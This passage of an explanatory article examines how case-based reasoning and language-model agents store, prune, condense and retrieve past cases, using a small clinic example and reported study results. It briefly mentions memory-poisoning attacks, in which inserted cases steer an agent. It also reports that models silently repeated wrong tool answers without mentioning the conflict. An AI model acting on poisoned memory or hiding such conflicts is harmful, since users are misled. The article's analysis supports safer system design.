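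They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. The embedding models struggled to include even 20 per cent of the correct descriptions in their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 descriptions, the best model found fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in its top two.

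The size of the embeddings cannot be the whole explanation, because Weller and colleagues could represent the smaller version of LIMIT with embeddings of only 12 numbers by adjusting the numbers directly, while the models they tested used between 1,024 and 4,096. They acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses. BM25, a keyword search method, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, but its score on the smaller version fell by more than 89 per cent when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given all 46 descriptions at once, but it could not be given millions of cases this way.

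An agent may need to retrieve two particular episodes together, such as one about a customer's refund and another about a change in the refund policy. If its embeddings cannot retrieve that pair, the agent will act on other episodes and may cite them as its reasons. Weller and colleagues cannot predict which combinations will fail, so the developer cannot warn the user about them.

### Deleting cases

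One remedy is to keep fewer cases. CBR researchers had a practical reason to do so long before embeddings became common, because as a case base grows, the added search time can eventually outweigh the benefit of the extra cases. They call this the swamping problem.

Smyth and Keane (1995), in *Remembering To Forget*, looked for cases that a system could delete without losing the ability to solve any problem. They define the coverage of a case as the set of problems that it can solve. Since nobody can list all future problems, they use the stored cases as a sample, and divide them into four categories:

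- An *auxiliary* case covers only problems that some other single case also covers, along with more.
- *Support* cases form a group with the same coverage, so any one of them is enough.
- A *spanning* case links regions that other cases cover independently.
- A *pivotal* case is one that no other case can solve.

Their method, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support, spanning and pivotal cases. They tested it on a house-valuation system that started with 50 cases, could store up to 75 and faced 160 problems. At the end, the system could still solve every problem with footprint deletion, compared with 86 per cent when it deleted cases at random and 80 per cent when it deleted those that saved the least time. The test was small, but it shows that a rarely used case can be important because it may be the only one that covers an unusual problem.

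Deleting cases can change decisions and explanations even when coverage is preserved. Suppose the clinic assumes that one case can solve another if staff took the same action in both and the two are no more than 4.5 apart. Cases A and D then form a support group, as do B and C, while E is pivotal. To reduce the case base to three, footprint deletion would remove either case from each pair. If A is kept, the program with k = 1 still admits the patient at (5, 5). If D is kept, the program sends the patient home, because the nearest remaining case is B or C. Deleting A also means that nobody can show the doctor the only case that gave an a fortiori reason to admit this patient.

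*Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* reports that footprint deletion is sensitive to noisy cases. A likely reason is that a wrongly recorded case disagrees with its neighbours, so none of them can solve it and it looks pivotal. *Remembering Why to Remember* (Leake and Wilson, 2000) adds that a compact case base with good coverage does not always perform well, especially when some kinds of problem are much more common. *Flexible Feature Deletion* (Leake and Schack) proposes removing parts of cases instead of whole cases. That keeps more precedents, but the deleted part could be the note that explains why patient A stayed in hospital.

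### Selecting prototypes

Developers can also start with an empty case base and add only the cases they need, an approach that *Remembering to Add* applies to CBR. In machine learning, choosing a small set of representative cases is called prototype selection. One simple method for k = 1, condensed nearest neighbour, starts with a single case and goes through the others, adding a case only if the current selection would give it the wrong action. It repeats this until a full pass adds no cases.

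At the clinic, this method starts with A and adds B, D and E. It leaves out C because B, the nearest selected case, has the same action. The four prototypes reproduce all five recorded actions, but they can change decisions for new patients. With the full case base, the program sends home a patient at (4, 8) because C is only one point away. With only the prototypes, the nearest case is A, so the program admits the patient.

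A doctor can inspect four hundred prototypes much more easily than the five million cases they were chosen from. Showing the prototypes is also faithful, because they are the cases the program uses. But a prototype doesn't show how many patients it represents, or how many similar patients received different treatment. The hospital could store those numbers with each prototype.

### Condensing episodes into lessons

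Many language-model agents reduce their memory through consolidation, in which a model turns past episodes into general written lessons and revises them as new episodes arrive. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated revision affects these lessons.

One of their results reached the press in a misleading form. They chose 19 problems from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions, revising the lessons after each problem, and used them to try the same problems again. Blasting News reported that it failed 54 per cent of the problems, the same figure as in the paper's abstract. However, the body of the paper gives 54 per cent as the model's remaining accuracy and 46 per cent as its failure rate. In one detailed result, the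 model solved 10 of the 19 problems and so failed 47 per cent.

The comparison with a perfect score may also exaggerate the harm. If GPT-5.4 had solved some of the 19 problems by luck, it would probably have failed a few on a second attempt even without lessons. In a larger and more informative test, with ten runs on 33 problems, average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one round of consolidation and 38.5 per cent after ten. Repeated revision therefore lowered accuracy considerably, even though the lessons came from correct solutions to the same problems.

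Zhang and colleagues changed what the model could do at each update to find out which part of the process caused the damage. They tested the resulting memories on new problems of the same types. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6 per cent of these problems without any memory.

| What happens after each problem | Accuracy after 400 updates |
|---|---|
| The model may rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| It may only add lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
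| It may add or delete lessons, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| It may only add lessons, and does not see the old ones | 70.0% |
| The system keeps the original episodes and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Allowing the model to delete lessons raised accuracy from 50 to 64 per cent, so a smaller memory is not necessarily worse. Rewriting lessons was more harmful, because each revision could remove a detail or introduce a mistake that carried into the next. Even the best set of lessons did not perform as well as the original episodes.

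Zhang and colleagues describe three ways in which lessons go wrong. The model may combine episodes that do not belong together. It may omit the conditions under which a lesson applies, so advice about moving an object misleads an agent that has to clean the object first. Or it may learn too much from near-duplicates, then do well on exact repeats of a problem but badly on small variations.

Agents based on four stronger, recent models also improved at first and then got worse when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 rose from 78 per cent without memory to a peak of 80, then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58, then fell to 48, which was still an overall gain. Each test had only 50 problems, and the highest of several scores is likely to include some luck, so the declines from the peak are probably somewhat overstated. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, some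 lesson-based memories did better than the original episodes.

The tests also put the whole memory into the model's input, whereas Memento retrieves a few cases, so original episodes may have a smaller advantage for agents like it. Keeping everything in the input also takes many tokens. In a related experiment, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000.

An agent's memory is easier to inspect when it holds lessons rather than full episodes. One memory in the study held 17 short lessons, which a person could read in a few minutes. Reading 400 full episodes would take days, and the reader still would not know which ones had influenced a particular answer.

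But a lesson can hide disagreement between the cases behind it. A model that condensed the clinic's five records might write: "Admit patients whose first reading is at least 5 and whose second is at most 5." This rule fits A, C, D and E, and a doctor could apply it without a computer. It is wrong about B, whom staff sent home with readings of (7, 5). If the clinic deletes the records after writing the rule, a doctor treating the patient at (5, 5) sees a clear reason for admission and cannot learn that staff once sent a sicker patient home.

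Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes and condensing them only selectively. The clinic could use the rule for everyday decisions and archive the five records, with a link from the rule to each one. That would save reading time but not storage, and it would let someone check the rule against the patients it came from.

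## Wrong, conflicting and outdated cases

In the clinic's weighted vote of three, the program admits the patient at (5, 5) by 1.000 to 0.833, and the whole score for admission comes from case A. Suppose a clerk typed "admitted" by mistake when patient A went home. Once someone corrects the record, all three cases support sending the new patient home, by 1.833 to 0.

As in the earlier example with k = 1, the explanation was faithful before the correction, although A's record was false. *A Fortiori Case Based Reasoning From Theory to Data* (Van Woerkom, 2024) summarises a common argument that training examples are real evidence for explaining a model because they typically serve as the gold standard it follows, but that argument depends on the records being right.

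The damage from an error also depends on the voting rule. In the weighted vote of three, an error in B or C would not change the decision, because A outweighs the two together. In the majority vote, B and C outvote A 2 to 1 to send the patient home. Correcting A only makes that decision unanimous, whereas an error in B or C would have decided the outcome. A hospital with little time for checking could therefore start with the records whose correction would change the decision.

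### What a larger k does

Using more cases protects a program against random errors. Suppose staff admitted every patient who resembled the query, but a clerk recorded the wrong action for a share p of them, at random. A majority vote of k cases goes wrong if more than half of the k records are wrong:

P(wrong decision) = Σ B(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over all j greater than k/2

B(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from k.

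| Share of records that are wrong | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |

The calculation assumes that all k patients needed the same treatment. As k grows, the program includes patients who are less like the query, and some of them may have rightly received different care. Weighting by distance also reduces the protection, since one very close case can outweigh the rest.

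A larger k does not help when similar cases share an error. If the hospital's software filled in "admitted" for every patient who arrived by ambulance, most of the nearest records for an ambulance patient could be wrong. When 60 per cent of the records near a query are wrong, a program with k = 1 makes the wrong decision 60 per cent of the time, and one with k = 11 does so about 75 per cent of the time. With the larger k, the doctor would also see more cases in favour of the wrong decision, so it would look better supported.

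### Finding suspect records

A simple way to look for errors is to let each case's neighbours vote on it. In the method known as edited nearest neighbour, a program compares every stored case with its nearest neighbours, often three, and removes the case if most of them have a different action. At the clinic, it would produce these results:

| Case | Three nearest cases | Their majority | Result |
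|---|---|---|---|
| A (admitted) | B, C, D | sent home | remove |
| B (sent home) | D, A, C | admitted | remove |
| C (sent home) | B, A, D | admitted | remove |
| D (admitted) | B, A, C | sent home | remove |
| E (sent home) | A, B, C | sent home | keep |

Only E would remain, and the program would send every future patient home, including the very ill one at (20, 20). Five cases are far too few for this method, but a large case base can have regions that are just as sparse.

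If the clinic first corrects A to "sent home", the method flags only D. Patient D had the highest first reading on record, and admission may well have been right. The method cannot distinguish an unusual patient from a typing mistake, because both disagree with their neighbours. It also misses errors that the neighbours share, and may flag the one correct record among them.

Another approach is to calculate each case's Shapley value over many queries whose correct answers are known. A case that mostly pushes the program towards wrong answers gets a negative value. This tests records against something outside the case base, but someone has to supply the correct answers. With either method, sending the suspect records to someone who can check the original notes is safer than deleting them automatically.

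### Precedents that conflict

The clinic's precedents also conflict, since staff admitted A but sent home B and C, who were at least as ill. If a higher reading always favours admission, a set of precedents is inconsistent when it contains an admitted patient X and a patient Y whom staff sent home, with

yᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every reading i

The clinic has two admitted patients and three who went home, which makes six pairs with opposite outcomes. Two of these, A with B and A with C, are inconsistent. Changing A to "sent home" resolves both conflicts, so this check points to A much more clearly than the neighbours' vote did. But it doesn't prove that A's record is wrong. Staff may have misjudged B and C, or had a reason for admitting A that the two readings don't show.

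In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) wrote software that applies this theory of precedent to data, ran it on a series of datasets, and found that the theory describes some types of dataset better than others. This is expected, because the definition requires an increase in a feature always to favour the same outcome. Age, for example, might favour admission for infants and the very old but not for people in between, so a check that treated higher age as more severe would report conflicts where the doctors had been consistent.

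A narrower kind of conflict occurs when two cases have identical descriptions but different outcomes. Paulino-Passos and Toni call a case base with such conflicts incoherent. Using their argumentation-based method, they compared keeping the conflicting cases, removing them, and merging each group into one case with the majority outcome. The table shows average accuracy for the ordinary version of the method. The COMPAS figures are averages over the settings they tried. The welfare data describe 2,000 invented applications for a benefit.

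| Data | Keep | Remove | Merge by majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 49.1% | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| Welfare benefit | 99.3% | 90.5% | 99.5% |

Removing conflicting cases from the welfare data gave worse results than keeping them, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points. When Paulino-Passos and Toni inspected the models, many had very few cases left, or only the default outcome, much like the clinic with only patient E. They tested a second version of the method, meant to deal with incoherence directly. It averaged 82.9 per cent on the welfare data with the conflicts left in, which they take as a sign that it is more sensitive to noise.

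Argumentation-based methods are particularly vulnerable to errors because they do not count cases. In the earlier example, patient F's fever was a reason for admission, but patient G, who had a fever and a nurse at home, was recorded as not admitted. If that record is wrong and staff admitted G, the program will wrongly decide against admitting a new patient with a fever and a nurse at home. Adding a hundred admitted patients with only a fever would not correct the mistake, because G's more specific case defeats them all. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new information can overturn an earlier conclusion, a property that Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) analyse in *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation*. This property lets a single case correct a general pattern, but it also means that an error in one case can overturn a pattern that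 was right.

### Agents that repeat stored errors

A system that stores its own decisions can spread an error to new cases. With k = 1 and the typing mistake in A, the clinic's program recommends admitting the patient at (5, 5). If staff follow this advice, the program stores that patient as another admission. Even after someone corrects A, the program recommends admitting a new patient with readings of (5, 6), because the nearest case is the stored patient at (5, 5). Checking the stored record against the hospital's notes would not reveal the problem, since staff did admit that patient.

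Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this problem in three agents based on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored cases. The researchers compared a fixed memory with three ways of adding cases: storing every attempt, only those that a language model approved, or only those that passed a check against the correct answer.

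| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts approved by the automatic judge | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The health-records agent that stored every attempt ended with 2,411 cases but did worse than the one that kept only its original 100. Storing only correct attempts worked best for all three agents. Xiong and colleagues checked attempts against the correct answers to simulate a careful human reviewer, but in real use nobody has the correct answer to every task.

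The researchers found that when the retrieved task closely resembled the new one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, which they call *experience following*. This makes the retrieved cases a more informative explanation of the agent's action, because they probably did shape it, but it also lets the agent copy mistakes. To measure the harm, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. The gap between the two versions widened over time if the agent stored everything or relied on the automatic judge.

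Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting cases that led to poor results. A program removed a case once the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average quality of the resulting attempts was too low. When the program measured quality against the correct answers, accuracy on health records rose from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent with about a fifth fewer cases. With the automatic judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. The method can also delete accurate records, because some cases look similar to new tasks but are poor examples of how to solve them.

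Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that an agent following a faulty rule leaves a record of faulty actions, and a language model that later summarises the record may infer the same rule again. They tested a design in which the agent keeps its raw records, writes any guidance it needs for the current task and discards the guidance afterwards. This worked better than storing the guidance in all four settings they compared. With the model Llama-4-Scout, the agent completed 54.7 per cent of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld when it discarded its guidance and 26.7 per cent when it stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next the difference was much smaller, 96.0 against 92.7 per cent.

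These results favour temporary guidance, but they do not show how often errors come back in the way Wang and colleagues describe. Their direct evidence consists of associations between old and new rules. The effects of the guidance also remain in the stored records after it is discarded, just as the patient at (5, 5) remains on file as an admission after A is corrected.

### Tracing a lesson to its source

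The previous section ended with a suggestion that the clinic should link its general rule to the five records behind it. WikiTrace, which Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) present in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, is an agent memory built on this idea. It has three linked layers:

- The *raw trajectory* is the complete record of one attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its actions, what it observed and whether it succeeded.
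- The *compilation* is a language model's account of why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- An *insight* is a short lesson that states what to do and when. The model writes up to three for each attempt, and each one links to the compilation and the trajectory it came from.

The model writes insights for each attempt separately, and nothing later rewrites or deletes them. This avoids the damage that Zhang's team found from repeated revision, but it allows insights to contradict one another. The agent has to settle such conflicts when it faces a new task:

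1. It receives all the insights, along with a list of the three past attempts whose tasks are most similar to the new one.
2. Its instructions tell it to open the source of an insight if the insight lacks a necessary detail, comes from a failed attempt or disagrees with another insight.
3. It searches the compilation or trajectory for the fact it needs, then follows, corrects or ignores the insight.
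4. If an action fails, it goes back to the sources.

In PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks based on Minecraft, an insight from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a procedure that another insight recommended. An agent that saw only the insights followed the wrong one and failed. With WikiTrace, the agent opened the record of the successful attempt, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task.

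Lee and colleagues first examined 355 failures across five memory systems, including WikiTrace. In each case, the agent failed the task with memory but had solved it in all three runs without memory. A language model, gpt-5.6-sol, compared each failed run with a run without memory, found where they diverged and chose a cause for the failure.

| Cause chosen by the language model | Failures |
|---|---|
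| The agent followed a wrong memory item | 70 |
| It followed a valid item that did not apply to the task | 41 |
| It misused a valid item | 45 |
| It followed one item and missed a better one | 28 |
| No link to a memory item | 171 |

The first four causes account for 184 failures, or 52 per cent. Only 20 per cent involved an item that was wrong in itself, so removing every false lesson would have prevented at most a minority of the failures. The causes are less certain than the exact counts make them look, because the judge read the agent's own account of its reasoning, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this account may differ from what produced the outcome.

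They then tested WikiTrace on eight groups of tasks. To see what the links added, they compared it with an agent that received the same insights but could not open the sources. *Regression* here means the share of tasks that the agent usually solves without memory but fails with it.

| | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (when run again) |
| Insights without sources | 87.0 | 6.5% |
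| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5% |

WikiTrace had the highest score on all eight groups of tasks and cost 1.17 times as much per task as the insights alone. Regression fell from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent, but memory did not cause all of those failures. The agent failed on 9.7 per cent of the tasks it usually solved when it was run again without any memory, so many of the failures counted as regression must come from ordinary variation between runs.

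Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to access to the sources, which they say is the only difference between the two agents. But by their own description, the agent with insights alone also lacked the instruction to check them. Even in runs where the WikiTrace agent opened no source, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the other agent and reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer insights. Some of the benefit may therefore come from telling the agent to check its insights. Opening the sources probably helped too, since the lead was larger in runs where the agent did so. In those runs, the lead was 8.3 points when the source changed the agent's plan and 4.4 points when it did not.

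A user can check a lesson by following its links, but these lead only to what the agent recorded. If that record contains an error or is out of date, the lesson can match it and still be wrong.

### Facts that used to be true

Suppose the clinic opened a home-monitoring service last year and no longer admits patients with readings like A's. A's record is accurate and may still determine the program's choice, but it is no longer a good reason for admission. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents. A memory's link to its source always remains correct, but the memory becomes stale if a newer record withdraws what it states.

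An agent may still use outdated information after the new version has been added. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements in which a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one on the same subject. For example, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The researchers explained the numbering to the model and told it to answer from the statements even if they contradicted ordinary knowledge.

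For each of 74 questions, the model received four statements. In one version, one statement was current and the other three were unrelated. In the other version, the outdated statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. This change reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 100 to 44.6 per cent and that of Qwen3-14B from 100 to 87.8 per cent. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer although its input also included the current statement.

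Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the full set of 100 questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent when the limit on retrieved text was raised from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the current statement was always retrieved. A user who saw that statement in the list of retrieved records would reasonably assume that the agent had used it.

Age may not be the only reason the models followed the old statements. Poikarayil and colleagues note that many of these statements, such as the one that Beaumarchais wrote the play, match what a model learns in training. Both models were also small. *When Context Changes* (2026) provides some evidence that familiarity is not the whole explanation. In its test, the same outdated value appeared either near the question or farther away. Moving it nearer raised the rate of outdated answers by 6.1 percentage points in text written by language models, although the facts stayed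 the same. Overall accuracy could still be high. For example, a Llama model answered 697 of 720 questions correctly.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that use tools. When they retrieved an old value and a new one together, they sometimes averaged the two, asked the user or chose the old one. The paper recommends a memory that overwrites the old value for facts that change. But overwriting has risks if the agent does it. In Patel's *Supersede* (2026), GPT-5.4 was 92 per cent accurate on questions about facts that had changed during a long conversation when it had the full conversation, and 77 per cent accurate when it had a limited memory that it maintained itself. Overwriting also destroys the evidence of what the agent believed when it made an earlier decision.

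A system can instead keep the old record but stop retrieving it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, file each memory under a key, such as "preferred tool for this type of file", and count the later observations that support it (s) or contradict it (f). They estimate how likely the memory is to be valid as:

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system withdraws a memory if it has at least five observations and q is below 0.3. After four supporting observations, it would take eleven contradictions to bring q below 0.3, so a second rule also withdraws a memory if its recent success rate is below 34 per cent. Withdrawn memories go into an archive that an auditor can read but the agent does not normally search.

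The paper also states that an agent does worse with memory than without it when mistakes from outdated records outweigh the benefit from records that are still correct. The probability of such a mistake is ξ × η, where ξ is the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated record and η is the probability that it then follows it. For example, an agent that retrieves outdated records in 60 per cent of its tasks and follows them half the time makes this mistake in 30 per cent of its tasks, so correct records must raise its success rate by at least 30 percentage points to compensate.

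In a simulation where the correct choice of tool reversed, an agent that kept every memory active succeeded 21.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent without memory and 95.0 per cent with TEPA. These tests used simple programs instead of language models, and every memory had a clear key. In a real case base, it may be much harder to tell that two differently worded episodes concern the same fact.

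Withdrawing a record also leaves in place any notes an agent has already made from it. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that summarises a pharmacy record and keeps using the summary after the hospital withdraws the record as misfiled. In Chu's tests on intensive-care data, the software removed the withdrawn document and everything derived from it, and none of the 288 medication lists that followed included the drug from that document. This shows that removal works when the software tracks which notes depend on which documents.

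A simpler policy is to keep no notes and reread the current records for every task. On short records, an agent that updated only the affected notes used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens overall as one that reread everything. With records of about 10,000 tokens, keeping notes took fewer tokens than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, but rereading only the relevant documents still took the fewest.

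Some false records are added deliberately. Researchers have shown that an attacker who can add cases to an agent's memory can influence its later actions.

### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

An agent could warn the user when a retrieved record contradicts its other information. Evidence on whether language models do this comes from a related situation, in which a software tool returns a wrong answer. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) first asked five open models 542 factual questions without tools, to find out what each could answer from memory. They then repeated the questions and supplied a tool's answer, which they had made either correct or incorrect.

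The four models trained to follow instructions mostly repeated the tool's answer. They kept a correct answer only 6.5 to 17.1 per cent of the time when the tool was wrong, and replaced a wrong answer with the tool's correct one 86.0 to 93.1 per cent of the time. Two annotators read 120 responses in which a model had followed a wrong tool, and found none that mentioned the disagreement.

The required answer format may have contributed to the lack of acknowledgements, since the researchers asked for the final answer after a fixed label. An earlier version of the test found 11 acknowledgements in 118 responses, but it used different questions and marking rules. The main tests covered models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A model with 70 billion did somewhat better, keeping its correct answer 21 per cent of the time.

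The results may not carry over directly to retrieved cases. When the researchers presented the same wrong answer as a retrieved passage instead of a tool's output, two of the five models followed it 11 and 35 percentage points less often, and the other three showed no clear change.

Asking a model to report conflicts can also make it disregard correct information far more often. When Varlamov and colleagues told one Llama model to flag disagreements and withhold its answer if necessary, the share of correct tool answers that it followed fell from 88 to 24 per cent. Ordinary software would be more reliable for the clinic. It could compare the records and print a fixed warning, such as "Two patients who were at least as ill as patient A went home", whatever the language model writes.

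## Situations unlike any stored case

Even if every record at the clinic were accurate, current and free of conflicts, the case base might contain no patient like the next one. A k-NN program would still produce a decision, because some stored case is always the nearest. For example, a patient might arrive with readings of (5, 28), where the second reading is more than three times the highest on record.

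| Case | Action taken | Distance from (5, 5) | Distance from (5, 28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 4) | admitted | 1 | 24.0 |
| B (7, 5) | sent home | 2 | 23.1 |
| C (5, 8) | sent home | 3 | 20.0 |
| D (9, 5) | admitted | 4 | 23.3 |
| E (1, 2) | sent home | 5 | 26.3 |

The weighted vote of three now uses C, B and D, and sending the patient home wins with 69 per cent. For the patient at (5, 5), admission won with 55 per cent. The program's answer therefore appears more certain for a patient who resembles nobody on record than for one close to several stored cases.

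As with CogCBR's probability, dividing by the total weight removes all information about how close the cases are overall. The total falls from 1.833 to 0.136, but the percentages don't show this drop.

The case base contains a good reason to admit this patient: staff admitted A, who had the same first reading and a far lower second one. If higher readings always favour admission, A is an a fortiori case for admission, and no patient whom staff sent home had both readings as high as this patient's. At (5, 5), by contrast, B and C supported sending the patient home. The precedents are therefore clearer for the unfamiliar patient, but the vote excludes A, who is only the fourth nearest.

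It is reasonable to copy the action from a similar case when the remaining differences are too small to matter. When the differences are large, their direction matters, and distance does not measure direction. A patient 20 points sicker than C is exactly as far from C as a patient 20 points healthier. The a fortiori argument uses the direction, but it depends on a rule that someone has to supply. A reading of 28 might also mean that the instrument is broken.

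### Testing whether similar problems have similar solutions

Case-based reasoning (CBR) assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues report that a 1997 analysis by Boi Faltings found this assumption holds on average in simple scenarios, and that researchers have confirmed it in many real domains. It can still fail for a particular case base and similarity measure, so developers should test it on their own system.

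One way to test the assumption is to check whether close pairs of stored cases share an action more often than distant pairs. The clinic's five cases form ten pairs. Staff took the same action in two of the five closest pairs and in two of the five most distant, so these records give no evidence that nearness matters.

Another test removes each case in turn and uses the remaining cases to decide it. With k = 1, the clinic's program gets only case C right. Ten pairs and five decisions are too few to prove much, but a hospital with thousands of records could run both tests to find out where the assumption fails. It might, for example, hold for young patients but not for old ones.

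Systems that adapt their cases also rely on the assumption that the most similar case is the easiest to adapt. Smyth and Keane questioned this because the most similar case may be impossible to adapt if the system lacks the necessary knowledge. For example, a similar patient's treatment plan may depend on a drug that the new patient cannot take, and the system may have no rule for replacing it. Their program Déjà Vu, which designs control software for industrial plants, therefore checks during retrieval how easily it could adapt each case.

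### Estimating and mapping coverage

The coverage of a case base is the range of situations it can handle correctly. By the rule from the deletion example (same action, no more than 4.5 apart), the clinic's other cases can solve A, B, C and D but not E, which suggests coverage of 80 per cent. But the program with k = 1 gets only one of the five right, because the estimate counts a situation as covered if a suitable case exists nearby, even if the program would choose a different one.

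Both figures also depend on the stored cases being representative of future ones. No stored case has a second reading above 8, so neither figure applies to the patient at (5, 28). This weakness is hard to avoid, because any situation missing from the case base is also missing from a test drawn from it.

Some tools look for gaps while people are still building the case base. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe one by McKenna and Smyth that ranks the gaps and suggests what kinds of case would fill them. McSherry's CaseMaker runs in the background while an author enters cases, and it recommends new ones that would add most to coverage.

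With two readings, the clinic could draw a map and shade every point within 4.5 of a stored case, but nobody can draw such a map for the 29 features of SupportPrim PT. A hospital could instead record every real query and count how many lie too far from any stored case. This would measure how well the stored cases cover the hospital's actual patients, but it would reveal gaps only after those patients had arrived.

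### Distance thresholds and the trust score

A simple safeguard is to retrieve only cases within a certain distance. The clinic can base the limit on its own records, where the distances from A, B, C, D and E to their nearest neighbours are 2.2, 2.0, 3.6, 2.0 and 4.5. With a limit of 4.5, the largest of these, the program would still handle the patient at (5, 5), but it would find no match for (5, 28) or for the patient at (20, 20) from the first section.

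A single distance limit suits some regions better than others. A patient 4 points from the nearest case may be very unusual where records are dense but normal where they are sparse. The limit also doesn't address conflicts between neighbouring cases.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a score that compares distances to the two sides of a decision. They designed it for any classifier, including one that does not use stored cases to decide:

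1. For each possible action, find the radius around each stored case that takes in ten cases with that action. Drop a chosen share of the cases with the largest radii, since these may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the query to the nearest remaining case with the chosen action, and to the nearest one with any other action.
3. Divide the second distance by the first.

trust score = d(query, nearest case with another action) / d(query, nearest case with the chosen action)

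A score below 1 means that the nearest case disagrees with the decision. The clinic has too few cases for step 1, but the other steps work. The score is 1/2 = 0.5, a clear warning, when the majority vote of three sends the patient at (5, 5) home, and 2 when the weighted vote admits the same patient.

At (5, 28), the decision to send the patient home scores 23.3/20 = 1.17. This is low, but higher than the score of 1 for a patient halfway between A and B. Like a vote share, the ratio stays the same when all distances double, so it cannot distinguish a patient on the boundary from one far from every stored patient. The score is also less useful when the program is itself a nearest-neighbour method. With k = 1 and no filtering, it never falls below 1.

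Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. They point out that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because even the best possible classifier makes mistakes where the outcomes are mixed.

They tested the score on five standard datasets with neural networks, random forests and logistic regression. It consistently identified right and wrong predictions better than the classifiers' own confidence did, although its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On larger image datasets, it gave little or no improvement, and they describe the result for CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, as "essentially a negative result". The abstract's claim that the score consistently outperforms confidence is therefore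 too broad. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that combines a query's similarity to its neighbours in every class with the classifier's own output.

### Credibility and conformal prediction

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for support in the training data at every layer of a neural network. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the query through the network and record the output of each layer.
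2. For each layer, find the 75 training examples whose outputs at that layer are most similar.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A high count means little support.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, several hundred examples with known labels that the developers kept out of training. The label's p-value is the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high.
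5. Choose the label with the highest p-value. That value is the prediction's *credibility*, and 1 minus the second-highest p-value is its *confidence*.

For a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6 per cent on letters and 9 per cent on digits rotated by 45 degrees, while the network's ordinary output probabilities averaged 33 and 31 per cent. A network trained on photographs of house numbers gave pictures of animals and objects 15 per cent credibility, compared with 52 per cent from the ordinary probabilities. The method barely changed accuracy on normal images.

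Credibility depends on the neighbours' labels, not on their distance. If the clinic applied this method directly to its two readings with k = 3, its patients at (5, 5) and (5, 28) would get the same credibility, because each has two neighbours who went home and one whom staff admitted. The method can work in a deep network because unfamiliar images often have neighbours with mixed labels, especially across several layers, but nothing guarantees that they will.

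Credibility is also less reliable when somebody deliberately alters an image. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) found that credibility could not catch such images without a significant loss of accuracy on normal ones. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) reports better results. In its tests on handwritten digits, altered images reached high credibility only when a person could see the changes, though the paper warns that a better attack might overturn this.

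Steps 3 to 5 are an example of *conformal prediction*, a general way to turn any measure of strangeness into a set of plausible answers. Let s(Q, a) be how strange the query Q looks if the right action is a. With n calibration cases, the usual formula is:

p(a) = (1 + the number of calibration cases at least as strange) / (n + 1)

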